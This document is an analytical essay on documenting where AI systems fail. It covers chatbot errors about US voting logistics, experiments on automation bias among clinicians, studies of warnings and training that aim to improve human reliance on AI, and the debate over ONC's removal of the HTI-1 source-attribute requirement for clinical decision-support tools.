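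Tang and colleagues found that when one developer builds a model and another modifies it, developers were unsure who should document biases, intended uses and the risks of particular contexts. The original developer's warnings may also become inaccurate after the modification. Tang and colleagues cite an industry study in which some modified versions were 21 times as likely as the original to produce toxic content.

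NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports on a study that tested seven chatbots before the US midterm elections in November 2026, conducted for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 13.9% of answers about how, when and where to vote were wrong or out of date, and 5.9% contained errors that could cause someone to miss a deadline, turn up on the wrong day or skip a required step. Anthropic's Claude gave wrong or outdated answers to one in three voting questions, Microsoft's Copilot to one in four, and OpenAI's ChatGPT to one in ten. When asked about Michigan's 4th congressional district, Claude gave registration deadlines later than the real ones.

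Anthropic replied that the testers had sent some questions through its developer interface, which other companies use to build products, and that some of Claude's key safeguards may not have been active there. The testers said a separate internal study had found similar results on this interface and the public website. NPR's report does not give figures showing how closely the results matched.

If Anthropic's reply is right, a company that used the developer interface to build a voter-information service would need to know that Claude may answer election questions less reliably there than on Anthropic's own website. If the testers are right, the safeguards made little difference, and Anthropic would need to warn the public too.

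A similar dispute arose in 2024, when election officials and researchers questioned five models through developer interfaces and judged more than half of the answers inaccurate. Meta objected that the testers had used Llama 2, a model for developers, according to CBS News' *AI chatbots are serving up wildly inaccurate election information, new study says*. Meta said its public assistant mostly directed people to election authorities when given the same questions. Anthropic acknowledged a cause, saying that it did not train its model often enough to provide up-to-date information about specific elections, as AP's *Chatbots' inaccurate, misleading responses about U.S. elections* (2024) reports.

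Anthropic therefore knew about this kind of failure more than two years before the midterms. It could have measured how often Claude got deadlines wrong, even though it could not have listed every wrong deadline in advance. The result would have depended on the test. AFP's *Spewing US election falsehoods, AI chatbots face scrutiny* describes a study by the start-up Forum AI in which almost 40% of answers to election questions contained a factual error. In the study that NPR covered, 5.1% of answers to all questions contained a clear factual error. Both studies found that chatbots made more mistakes about voting logistics than about candidates, which may be more useful for a voter to know than either overall rate.

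### Ignorance or a choice not to test?

When a manual does not warn of a failure, users cannot tell whether the developer was unable to find it, never thought to look, decided not to look, or found it and kept quiet. A developer that knew of the failure also has a reason to claim it did not. The developer's internal records could often show which explanation is true, if staff dated them at the time.

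| Why the warning is missing | What the records would show |
|---|---|
| The developer could not find the failure | Too few cases from the group, and attempts to obtain more |
| Nobody thought to look | A test plan without the group, and no earlier complaint or research that pointed to it |
| Someone decided not to look | A proposal, complaint or published warning, with no test afterwards |
| Someone found the failure and kept quiet | Test results that do not appear in the customer's documents |

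The test plan is most informative if the developer wrote it before seeing any results. It should list the groups and conditions that staff considered, how many cases they had from each, and why they left any out. A record that staff had only 20 cases and that three hospitals declined to share more is evidence of honest ignorance. If an engineer proposed a two-day analysis of existing data and a manager refused, the developer chose not to find out. A log of every analysis that staff ran would show whether they published only the favourable ones.

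Once a developer receives a complaint, it can no longer claim that it had no reason to look for a failure. Public reports can have the same effect. De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, used a language model to pick out 286 workplace incidents from a public database, and argue that developers have not used such incidents when designing systems. A developer whose product resembles one in the database would find it harder to claim that nobody could have foreseen the failure.

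A company that expects a lawsuit may avoid recording suspected failures, so an empty file could mean that nobody suspected any or that nobody wrote them down. Small developers may keep poor records simply because they have few staff.

A developer can remove some of this doubt by stating which failures it has not yet investigated. *CLARITY* (2025) describes a system that questions patients and directs them to the right kind of doctor. Its developers report that they had not yet formally analyzed why the system sometimes asked too few questions. They scheduled the analysis for the last quarter of 2025, assigned it to a team of clinicians and product specialists, and specified which conversations the team would sample. A hospital considering the system can ask for the results, and if the analysis was never done, the developers cannot claim they were unaware that it was needed.

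## Does knowing where a system fails reduce automation bias?

Telling people where a system fails sometimes helps them override it when it is wrong, but experimental results are mixed. The most direct tests used online workers and fairly simple tasks. Recent studies of doctors have measured how often wrong advice misleads them, but not whether warning them about a specific situation where the system fails would have protected them.

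### How often wrong advice overturns right judgement

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) measured automation bias among 28 pathology experts, 25 of them pathologists. Each expert estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Laboratories need this estimate because some genetic tests work only if a sample contains enough tumour. The experts first judged the images alone. Two weeks later, they judged the same images with an AI system's estimate on the screen. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half the images.

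The researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum share of tumour cells needed for one kind of DNA sequencing. In 38 of the 560 AI-aided readings, about 7%, an expert whose unaided estimate had been right switched to a wrong one after seeing a wrong AI estimate. In another 29, an expert who had been wrong switched to a right estimate after seeing a right one from the AI. Switching to the AI's side therefore did slightly more harm than good at this threshold, even though the AI reduced the experts' average error from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

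Time pressure did not change how often wrong AI advice overturned a correct judgement, which happened in 19 of 280 readings both with and without the countdown. The resulting errors were larger under time pressure, averaging 27.8 points compared with 19.4, but 19 cases in each group are too few to be sure of the difference. The evidence is firmer that the experts relied on the AI more when rushed. On a scale from 0 (ignoring its estimate) to 1 (adopting it completely), their average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54, a statistically significant increase. Experts with more years of experience relied on it less.

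Some of the 38 cases may not be automation bias, because people often give a different estimate when they see an image a second time. No group repeated the task without the AI, so it is unclear how often this happens. But the 7% rate understates how often wrong advice misleads an expert who was initially right, because the 560 readings include many in which the AI was right or the expert was already wrong.

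The measured rate of automation bias depends heavily on the denominator. In *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy* (2026), clinicians assessed patients for disease of the larynx, or voice box, before and after reviewing the output of a model that analyses sound. In 102 of 800 assessments, the clinician was right at first and the model was wrong. The clinician switched to the model's answer in 24 of these, which is 23.5% of the 102 but 3% of all 800 assessments.

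Physicians followed wrong advice somewhat more often when it came from a language model. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that 46 physicians answered 70.8% of questions correctly alone and 82.6% with the model's help. When a physician had been right and the model was wrong, the physician followed the model 35.4% of the time, though the true rate could be anywhere from about 22% to 49%.

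*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes the experiment with the most dramatic figures. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had actually written the suggestions, making the first ten correct to establish the system's credibility and 12 of the remaining 40 wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The ten correct suggestions at the start may have made the radiologists unusually trusting, so these figures are a poor guide to how often a real product would mislead them.

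A warning about where the AI system fails might have helped the pathologists, but the experiment cannot show whether it would have changed any of their estimates, because the researchers varied only the presence of the AI and the countdown. The system had trained on only one of the three image collections in the experiment. It was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest, which Rosbach and colleagues attribute to differences between the collections. "Tissue from a source other than the training collection" could therefore have been a failure context.

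### What a precise warning is worth

Suppose a nurse without the invented triage tool would be right for 80% of patients, whether or not they take beta-blockers. The table compares four ways she could use the tool for the same 1,000 patients as before. "Overriding" means ignoring the tool and using her own judgement.

| What the nurse does | Right among 900 common cases | Right among 100 patients on beta-blockers | Overall accuracy |
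|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the tool | 846 | 54 | 90.0% |
| Overrides it only for patients on beta-blockers | 846 | 80 | 92.6% |
| Overrides it for a random 10% of patients | 833.4 | 56.6 | 89.0% |
| Never uses it | 720 | 80 | 80.0% |

If the manual names beta-blockers, she overrides the tool 100 times. If it warns only that accuracy may vary, she might also override the tool 100 times, but without knowing which cases to choose. Most of the advice she rejected would be good, so she would get 890 cases right, ten fewer than if she had always followed the tool.

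The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- She is as good with patients on beta-blockers as with others. If their slow pulse misled her too and she was right for only 54 of the 100, the specific warning would gain nothing.
- She notices every patient who takes beta-blockers and always acts on the warning. If she did so for only half of them, overall accuracy would be 91.3%.
- The specific warning does not affect how she treats the other 900 patients. If it also led her to override the tool at random for about 186 of them, the whole benefit would disappear.
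- The vague warning makes her override cases at random. If she picked out cases that looked odd to her, and was good at spotting the tool's errors, she would do better than 89%.
- All errors matter equally, and using her own judgement takes no extra time. In a real emergency department, a missed case of sepsis is much worse than a false alarm.

### Learning the pattern from experience

A nurse could in principle discover the problem with beta-blockers from the tool's mistakes. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested how well people learn such patterns. Online workers played a game in which objects of different shapes, sizes and colours moved along a production line, and an AI adviser called Marvin judged whether each one was defective. Workers earned four cents for accepting a right answer and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. They could also reject the advice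 and have a computer supply the right answer, for no gain or loss. They had no way to spot a defect themselves, so they could score well only by learning when Marvin was wrong.

Workers learned best when the errors followed a simple rule. In one version, Marvin was wrong about every small circle and right about everything else. One worker learned to reject the advice for small red circles, then for small blue ones, and took about 45 rounds to work out that colour was irrelevant. Scores were lower when the errors followed two rules instead of one, and they generally fell as the number of visible features increased.

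The errors also had to be consistent. When Marvin was always right outside the error-prone group and wrong 70% or 85% of the time inside it, more workers made the best choice as the game went on. When Marvin was also wrong 15% of the time outside the group, the share who made the best choice stayed close to half. The payments may partly explain this. At a 15% error rate, accepting Marvin's advice outside the group earned an average of only one cent, so workers lost very little by rejecting all of Marvin's advice.

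The researchers recruited 25 workers for each condition and excluded the lowest-scoring quarter to remove careless participants. Some of the excluded workers may have been trying hard and failing to learn, so the published results could make learning look easier than it was.

The triage tool resembles the version of the game that workers struggled with, because it is wrong for 46% of patients on beta-blockers and for 6% of everyone else. The workers also learned after every decision whether Marvin had been right, whereas a nurse may never hear what happened to a patient she sent to another ward. This strengthens the case for telling her about the pattern, but it isn't evidence that telling her would work, because Bansal and colleagues never described the pattern in Marvin's errors to anyone.

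What users learn about where a system fails can also go out of date. *Beyond Accuracy* cites an earlier study in which an update that made an AI system more accurate overall could still make its users' results worse if it introduced errors in cases where they had learned to trust the system. A printed warning can also go out of date if the developer updates the software but not the manual.

### Telling people about failures

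In three studies reported in *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet et al., 2003), students looked at slides of terrain and decided, with the help of an automated aid, whether a camouflaged soldier was present. The students trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make mistakes they distrusted even reliable aids. Students who had an explanation of why the aid might err trusted it and relied on it more.

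The explanation therefore reduced excessive distrust, which is the opposite of automation bias. The same explanation could do harm with a poor aid. Knowing *why* an aid makes mistakes also does not necessarily help people predict *when* it will make one.

In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tested something much closer to a failure context. They recruited 225 online workers for three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, classifying satellite images and identifying birds. In each task, a third of the participants worked alone and a third saw answers from a simulated AI. The final third saw the same kind of answers, plus a note whenever a case belonged to a group in which the AI did badly. A note might read that the model was 20% accurate for this type of case.

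Each person judged 30 cases. The AI was right on 19 of the 20 ordinary cases, but on only two of five in one group where it was weak and one of five in another. The researchers told everyone who used the AI that it was 90% accurate, although its accuracy in the experiment was 73%.

On the reviews and the birds, participants who saw the notes did significantly better than people working alone. The two groups did not differ overall on the satellite images, where people working alone were already right about 90% of the time. The notes produced no significant overall improvement over having the AI without notes in any of the three tasks. Each group had at most 25 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest improvement.

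The notes significantly improved accuracy in one of the six weak groups, a pair of similar woodpecker species. People who saw only the AI's answers did worse on these birds than people working alone, so the AI's wrong answers had misled them. People who also saw the notes avoided most of this harm. This is the most direct evidence in these experiments that a specific warning can reduce automation bias. As in the triage example, the warning worked where people could do better without the AI.

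For the hotel reviews, the notes made no significant difference in either of the groups where the AI was weak. These were reviews of fewer than 50 words and reviews with more than three exclamation marks, both of which are easy to recognise. People working alone were right about only 56% of reviews, so participants who distrusted the AI had little else to rely on. They could still have used the notes, because every review was either genuine or fake. Someone who knew that the AI was right 20% of the time could have chosen the opposite answer and been right 80% of the time.

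Most of the improvement on the reviews came from ordinary cases, where no note appeared and participants followed the AI more. They may have taken the absence of a note as a sign that the advice was sound. That was safe in this experiment because the researchers had designed every weak group. It could be dangerous with a real product, because a developer can warn only about the weaknesses it has found. A nurse who reads a warning about beta-blockers might become too confident in the system's advice for patients on another drug, even if nobody has tested the system on such patients.

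The notes also appeared on the screen beside each relevant case, so participants did not have to remember a warning or notice that it applied. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) tested training people in advance, which is closer to asking staff to learn from a document. An algorithm searched earlier participants' results for groups of similar cases in which people used the AI too much or too little, and a language model described each group. During training, participants tried an example from each group and learned whether they and the AI had been right. They then read the group's description, with advice on whether to use the AI there, and reviewed any examples they had got wrong.

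Participants in the first task looked for traffic lights in blurred photographs of roads. In the second, they answered multiple-choice exam questions with help from GPT-3.5, an early and now outdated ChatGPT model. Some participants also saw on-screen recommendations about when to use the AI.

| Condition | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
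| Person with AI | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Person with AI, after training | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Person with AI and recommendations, no training | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| Person with AI and recommendations, after training | 79.9% | 73.7% |

Among the groups that used the AI for traffic lights, only the group that received training but no recommendations did significantly better than the group that received neither. Each group had about 50 online workers. Training also made people faster, and they chose the AI's answer for 25.5% of images, up from 16.5%. As with the hotel reviews, part of the benefit may have come from using the AI more.

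Training made no difference on the exam questions. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5's written explanations often showed uncertainty, which already helped people decide when to look for another answer. The AI was also much better than the participants, so they would have had fewer good reasons to override it. The on-screen recommendations seem to have lowered accuracy for people without the training, though this result was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

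Before starting the traffic-light task, everyone, trained or not, read a "human-AI card" modelled on a model card. It gave the AI's overall accuracy (78%) and its accuracy in six image categories. People who used the AI with only this card did no better than people working without the AI. Every group read the card, so the experiment doesn't show how much it helped.

The card also had a flaw that a real model card could easily have. It reported the AI's accuracy by subgroup, but the subgroups didn't give readers a usable way to tell when the AI was likely to fail. The AI was by far the least accurate, at 62%, on images with one to four traffic lights. But participants were trying to find out whether an image contained a traffic light, so they could not recognise this category without already knowing the answer. The categories they could recognise, such as images without cars, had accuracies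 between 75% and 83%, too close to the average to be of much use.

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, investigated why earlier attempts to teach people about the failures of large language models had not fully succeeded. They confirmed that errors cluster in groups of questions that people can name, so there is something to teach, but automated methods were weak at finding those groups. In their user study, teaching helped people anticipate when a model was likely to be wrong, but it did not show the same benefit for the accuracy of people and AI working together.

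One possible reason is that people can expect an error without being able to correct it. Another is that a small experiment that reports only overall accuracy could miss the benefit of a very useful warning. In the triage example, the warning about beta-blockers raises overall accuracy only from 90% to 92.6%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this improvement, a researcher would need roughly 1,800 patients with the warning and 1,800 without. Among patients on beta-blockers, accuracy rises from 54% to 80%, and roughly 50 of these patients in each group would be enough to detect the change.

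### Disclaimers, confidence scores and explanations

None of these experiments compared a specific failure context with a general disclaimer. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) suggests that stating a system's goals and limitations can set realistic expectations, and that a disclaimer or an extra click can slow people down at critical moments. Slowing down could help a user who can check the answer, but a disclaimer doesn't tell her which cases to check. People may also stop reading it. Cabrera and colleagues limited their notes to a few important groups partly because people tend to ignore messages that appear continuously.

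A confidence score changes from case to case, so it could direct attention better than a disclaimer. Mozannar and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants predicted people's incomes better when they could see estimates of their own confidence and the AI's. In the traffic-light task, however, participants saw the AI's confidence score for every image, and those without training did no better than people working without the AI.

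A confidence score also reflects only the information the model has. The triage tool's inputs don't include medication, so two patients with the same inputs would get the same score even if only one of them took beta-blockers. A written warning about beta-blockers would give the nurse information that the score can't.

*Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) summarises research in which explanations alone did not reduce overreliance on AI and sometimes increased it, possibly by making people trust the system more. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports the same of visual and written explanations in medicine. It adds that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to check. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, pathologists saw which cells the AI had detected, along with examples meant to explain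 its reasoning, but they still abandoned some correct judgements after seeing its wrong estimates.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, physicians followed the model's advice more often when it came with a supporting citation, whether the advice was right or wrong. Physicians who had been wrong adopted right advice 77% of the time with a citation and 34% without one. Physicians who had been right resisted wrong advice 35% of the time with a citation and 92% without one. If the citations caused both changes, they would improve overall accuracy only if disagreements in which the model was right outnumbered those in which the physician was right by at least a third. The physicians seem to have treated a citation as a sign that the advice was right, even though cited advice was often wrong.

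### Relying too little

Rejecting correct advice can be a bigger problem than automation bias. In *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy*, clinicians were right in about 50% of assessments before they saw the model's output and about 57% afterwards, but would have been right in 67% if they had always adopted its answer. In the 240 assessments where they first disagreed with the model and it was right, they adopted its answer only 94 times.

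The clinicians were also poor at telling good advice from bad. When they disagreed with the model, they adopted its answer 39.2% of the time when it was right and 30.2% of the time when it was wrong, a difference that was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A general warning to be careful would probably have lowered both percentages. To raise the first and lower the second, the clinicians would have needed a way to recognise when the model was likely to be wrong.

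Making an aid more useful does not ensure that people use it well. *Leaving money on the table* (2025), a study of 127 people doing a detection task, found that they used diagnostic aids less efficiently as the aids became more useful. Similarly, in the market experiment by Erlei and colleagues, participants who could identify a system that was right 90% of the time still made many decisions without it.

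A precise warning can help a user who is too sceptical more than one who always follows the tool. Suppose the nurse distrusts the triage tool in general and overrides it for a random 30% of patients, which gives her an accuracy of 87%. If a warning about beta-blockers persuades her to override the tool for patients on beta-blockers and follow it for everyone else, her accuracy rises to 92.6%, or 56 more right decisions per 1,000 patients. About 38 of these come from following the tool more often for other patients, and about 18 from overriding it more often for patients on beta-blockers.

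This matches what happened with the hotel reviews, where people benefited mainly by following the AI more in ordinary cases. A hospital that measured only how often nurses overrode the tool would see the rate fall from 30% to 10% and might conclude that automation bias had grown, even though the nurses were making better decisions. To judge the warning, the hospital would have to count overrides of right and wrong advice separately.

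### Tests in real work

None of the experiments described here gave professionals a developer's own documentation and then tracked their decisions in ordinary work. The human-AI card comes closest to real documentation, but its readers were online workers looking at blurred photographs. The studies of pathologists, radiologists and other clinicians had participants more like real users, but they tested the effect of advice rather than the effect of warnings about that advice.

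Research on AI in live consultations is also at an early stage. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised studies of language models for diagnosis have used written cases or structured tasks. Its own consultations took place in real time but were simulated. A doctor reading a written case has all the relevant facts on one page, but during a consultation she is still collecting them. She might receive the advice before she has asked a question, such as which drugs the patient takes, that would reveal a failure context.

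*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in actual care. To check whether doctors were copying the chatbot's assessments, the researchers compared the clinical notes of doctors who had its help with the notes of those who did not. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, and diagnoses, test ordering and treatment plans did not differ significantly. The researchers took this as strong evidence that doctors were not adopting the chatbot's content directly.

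That result is more reassuring than the laboratory figures, but it does not rule out automation bias. If doctors followed a small number of wrong suggestions, their notes could still look normal overall. To find such cases, the researchers would have had to identify the wrong suggestions and check what each doctor did next. The trial also compared doctors with and without the chatbot's help, so it did not test whether knowing where the chatbot failed made a difference.

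A hospital could test a warning on its own staff by putting it in the manual for some nurses and on the screen for others. It could then count how often each group followed the tool when it was wrong and overrode it when it was right. Both groups would get the warning, because the hospital could hardly justify hiding a known danger from half of its nurses. About 1,000 arrivals would be enough to detect the large improvement among patients on beta-blockers in the triage example, although the hospital would need more if a few nurses saw most of these patients.

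## Do users read failure documentation when it is required?

American clinicians seem to have made little use of the source attributes that certification required for their decision-support tools. It is much less clear whether the hospital staff who buy and oversee the tools read these attributes. Even a precise warning about patients on beta-blockers is useless if nobody who can act on it reads it. ONC gave low readership as a reason for abolishing the requirement.

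### What the rule required

The requirement came from the Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability rule (HTI-1), which ONC (2024) published in January 2024. ONC's parent department, HHS (2023), had announced it a month earlier as a way for "clinical users" to get a consistent set of basic information about the algorithms in their record software. The rule applied to certified software, which supported care at more than 96% of US hospitals.

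Epic, Amazon and Google opposed the draft rule, according to *HHS rule goes into effect after pushback from Epic, Amazon* in Becker's Hospital Review. *ASTP finalizes just part of HTI-2* in Healthcare IT News reports that developers also worried about the amount of work and the tight timetable.

Record-software companies had until 31 December 2024 to comply. Several of the 31 attributes for predictive tools could help a reader work out where a tool fails. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), a letter from the California Attorney General (2026) and a blog post, Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), between them describe the main ones. For the invented triage tool, they might have contained the following:

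- Intended use: sorting adults on arrival at an emergency department, with nurses as the users.
- Out-of-scope use: deciding who can go home.
- Known risks and limitations: the high error rate among patients on beta-blockers, if the developer had found it.
- Training and test data: how many of the patients took beta-blockers, which would show whether the developer could have found it.
- Validation and performance: how the developer tested the tool, and its error rates.
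- Maintenance and monitoring: how the developer would look for new failures after the sale.

Only the entry on known risks would explicitly identify the failure context, but a careful reader could still suspect a problem from the other entries. For example, if the test data came from a children's hospital, a pharmacist might guess that few of the patients took drugs to slow the heart.

HIMSS notes that companies could show the attributes directly on the screen, behind a further click or through a link to another page. A nurse might see the warning beside the patient's name, or she might have to leave the patient's record, find the tool in a menu and open a separate document. Both arrangements met the requirement, but the second is much closer to a printed manual, and a nurse with a queue of patients has little reason to look for the document.

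Coverage was also uneven, because the attributes could be blank for tools from other companies. According to Healthcare IT News, ONC had considered requiring the software to show when another company's attributes were unavailable, but dropped the idea. A doctor who found no warning for such a tool could easily have assumed it had no known problems, when its developer had not supplied the attributes.

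### How the requirement ended

On 29 December 2025, ONC (then called ASTP/ONC) proposed removing the source attributes as part of a wider plan called HTI-5. The stated aims of the proposal, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025), were to reduce regulatory burden, give developers and healthcare providers more flexibility, and support innovation. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports that ONC justified the removal by saying that nobody had demonstrated that the attributes were clinically useful and that removing them fitted the White House's policy of deregulating AI.

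The proposal was also meant to implement an executive order on deregulation that President Trump issued on 31 January 2025, when the attributes had been compulsory for one month. The push to cut rules therefore came before anyone could have known much about whether hospitals were using the attributes, though ONC's later argument about low readership could still be right.

ONC received more than 6,400 comments on the whole plan, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*, and scaled it back considerably. It removed 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria instead of the 34 it had proposed, and kept the privacy and security criteria it had planned to drop. It did not change its proposal on source attributes.

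ONC published the final rule on 28 October 2026. The National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* lists the duties that end on 28 December: supporting source attributes, letting users read and change them, and managing the risks of predictive tools. Legal 500 points out that the rule removes the attributes for older tools based on written medical evidence as well as for predictive ones.

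ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) opens with a general case for lighter regulation, which doesn't depend on whether anyone read the attributes. ONC expects that developers "will have more time to support providers' specific technological needs" and that cheaper certification will bring in more competitors, giving hospitals more products to choose from.

### The case for removing them

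According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC's more specific reasons were that clinicians rarely opened the attributes during care, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination in health care.

The point about clinicians' time is strong. Suppose reading the attributes for one tool takes five minutes and a hospital has ten predictive tools. If each of its 1,000 clinicians read everything once, they would spend about 833 hours in total, and they would have to read it again whenever the developers updated the tools. Most of it would also be irrelevant to the patient they were treating. A clinician who sees another patient instead of reading it may well be making the right choice.

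HHS estimates that the rule will save $1.55 billion, but this figure covers everything in HTI-5, including the 14 criteria unrelated to AI documentation, so it does not show how much developers spent on source attributes. Much of that spending cannot be recovered because developers have already written the first version. For this documentation, the rule can save only the cost of updating the entries and writing new ones for new tools.

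ONC's argument about other regulators leaves a large gap. Nonalgorithmic notes that many decision-support tools inside health records fall outside the FDA's device review. Epic's sepsis model was one of them. The rule against discrimination is the main federal protection left for these tools. It might help if a tool made more errors for one sex or race, but it would be a poor way to deal with a tool that fails on scans from an older machine.

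The EHR Association (2026), the trade body for companies that make health-record software, welcomed the final rule while still studying it. It said it was pleased that ONC had adopted several of its recommendations, but its statement does not mention source attributes, so it is little evidence of how much the companies minded this duty.

### The case for keeping them

A large majority of public comments opposed removing the decision-support requirements, according to Nonalgorithmic. The American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the requirements as they were, TechTarget reports. Hospitals and clinicians objected that without standard disclosures, they would have to vet AI themselves, according to The Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026).

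This objection is partly about duplicated work. A developer that knows what data it used to train a tool can document this once. If it doesn't, and 300 hospitals that buy the tool each spend ten hours getting this information from the developer, they spend 3,000 hours in total and the developer has to handle 300 enquiries. A small hospital may not know what to ask, or may be too minor a customer to get a reply.

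ONC replied to a broader version of this complaint, about all the functions that certification would no longer guarantee. It argued that customers probably pay for these functions already, and that if developers start charging for them separately, "customers may now be able to see the cost of a specific functionality". According to Legal 500, ONC also assumed that developers would invest their savings in new technology rather than cut their prices. Hospitals could therefore end up paying the same for their software while also spending money or staff time to get the information that used to come with it.

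Charging separately for a warning is odd, though it might suit an optional feature. A hospital that does not know about the problem with beta-blockers cannot judge what the warning is worth, and once the developer has described the problem, the hospital no longer needs to buy the warning.

Elsewhere in the rule, ONC reasoned that well-established functions would remain available because nearly every hospital already had them. Legal 500 gives family health history as an example. This reasoning applies poorly to source attributes, which had been compulsory for less than a year when ONC proposed to remove them. ONC itself argued that clinicians rarely opened them. If so, developers would have little commercial reason to keep providing them.

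Hospitals also have an interest in the outcome, because they received the information without having to negotiate for it. According to the published summaries of their comments, they objected in principle. The case for keeping the attributes would have been stronger with a list of tools that hospitals had rejected, restricted or switched off because of what they read.

### Did anyone count the readers?

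According to The National Law Review, ONC relied on developers' reports that most clinical users did not engage with the attributes. Developers can count how often people open a page in their software, so they were well placed to know. But they also bore the cost of the requirement, and a general report is weaker evidence than the counts themselves. None of the accounts of the rule cited here gives the number of views, the number of hospitals or the period covered.

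Without such counts, we can learn very little from the lack of published evidence that committees read the attributes, because reading a document in a committee room leaves no public trace. Suppose there is a 50% chance that hospital committees are widely reading the attributes and, if they are, a 10% chance that someone will publish proof of it within a year. If the year passes without any proof, the chance that committees are reading them falls only to about 47%.

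Developers' view counts would be much better evidence, but they would also need careful interpretation. Under HTI-1, each hospital chose a limited set of users who could see the attributes. Suppose a hospital with 1,000 clinicians gave access to 12 people on its AI committee, and all 12 read every word. The developer could truthfully report that 98.8% of clinicians had never opened the page. A fair measure would be the number of readers divided by the number of people who had access and a reason to look.

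A count of page views would also miss some readers. One member of the committee might download the attributes and email them around, and the developer would then record a single view for a document that a dozen people had discussed.

Records from another federal programme show what regulators can learn by counting approvals. WISeR is a Medicare pilot in six states in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, obtained documents covering the pilot's first three months through a lawsuit. Nonalgorithmic reports that in Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the total rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the rest. The clinicians therefore approved about 58% of the requests that the AI had not. People can debate what that figure means, but the dispute over source attributes took place without any comparable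 figure.

### Purchasers and clinicians

Some commenters told ONC that it was focusing on the wrong readers, and that the people who needed the attributes were those responsible for buying tools, overseeing them and keeping patients safe. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) argues the same, and adds that the attributes were never meant mainly for individual clinicians at the point of care.

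In 2023, however, HHS named "clinical users" as the beneficiaries, and a year later ONC was encouraging doctors to ask for the attributes. If HTI-1 was supposed to give clinicians this information, their lack of interest counts against it. But the documentation could still be worth having if other readers use it.

A committee can make much better use of the time. In the example of the hospital with ten tools, five committee members could read everything in a total of just over four hours, compared with 833 hours for all the clinicians. Unlike a nurse, they can also refuse to buy a tool, keep it off a ward, ask the developer for missing results, or put a notice on the screen for the patients concerned.

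One reading of a warning could therefore improve many decisions. Suppose an emergency department uses the invented triage tool for all 40,000 patients it sees in a year, about 4,000 of whom take beta-blockers. If a pharmacist on the committee reads the warning once and arranges for a notice to appear whenever one of these patients arrives, and the nurses act on it, the number of right decisions among the 4,000 rises from 2,160 to 3,200. The developer's log for that year would show one view of the warning and 40,000 uses of the tool.

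This works only if the warning exists, the committee passes it on and the nurses can do better than the tool. Clinicians still need to know about failures even when a committee reads the documentation, but they can learn about them from a short notice on the right patients, which takes far less reading than a page of 31 entries.

Some evidence suggests that institutions at least planned to use the attributes. *Appendix C — ONC HTI-1*, part of a guide to governing AI, tells institutions to demand the full set for every clinical tool they buy for use with a certified record, and includes it in a checklist for new tools. But this advice doesn't show what any hospital did, and staff can tick a box to confirm that a document has arrived without opening it.

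The attributes had a second use for institutions, even those that did not read them at the time of purchase. Nonalgorithmic points out that a hospital could keep them and later compare what the developer had said with how the tool performed. A count of readers in an ordinary year would greatly undervalue a document kept for this purpose, because it may be needed only if something goes wrong.

### Was one year long enough?

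ONC published its proposal 363 days after the deadline for supplying the attributes. That is probably long enough to see whether clinicians, who use the tools daily, are forming a habit of reading the attributes, but it is a short time for purchasers. A hospital that has ten predictive tools and reconsiders each one every five years makes about two such decisions a year. It already owned most of its tools when the attributes appeared, so they could not have influenced those purchases.

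Committees also had to learn that the attributes existed, decide who should see them and work out how to use them. Many hospitals may have had no AI committee in 2025. One would therefore expect low use in the first year whether the document was worthless or institutions were slow to adopt a useful one.

After the proposal, hospitals knew that the requirement might soon end, so they had less reason to build a purchasing process around it, and developers had less reason to improve their entries. Another ten months passed before the final rule, which could otherwise have provided better evidence.

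In a longer trial, developers would have kept paying for documents that might never be read. ONC could have limited this expense by keeping only the entries on out-of-scope use, known risks and performance while it collected figures on who opened them. Those entries are the most likely to change a decision, and more people might have read a shorter document.

### Were the attributes worth reading?

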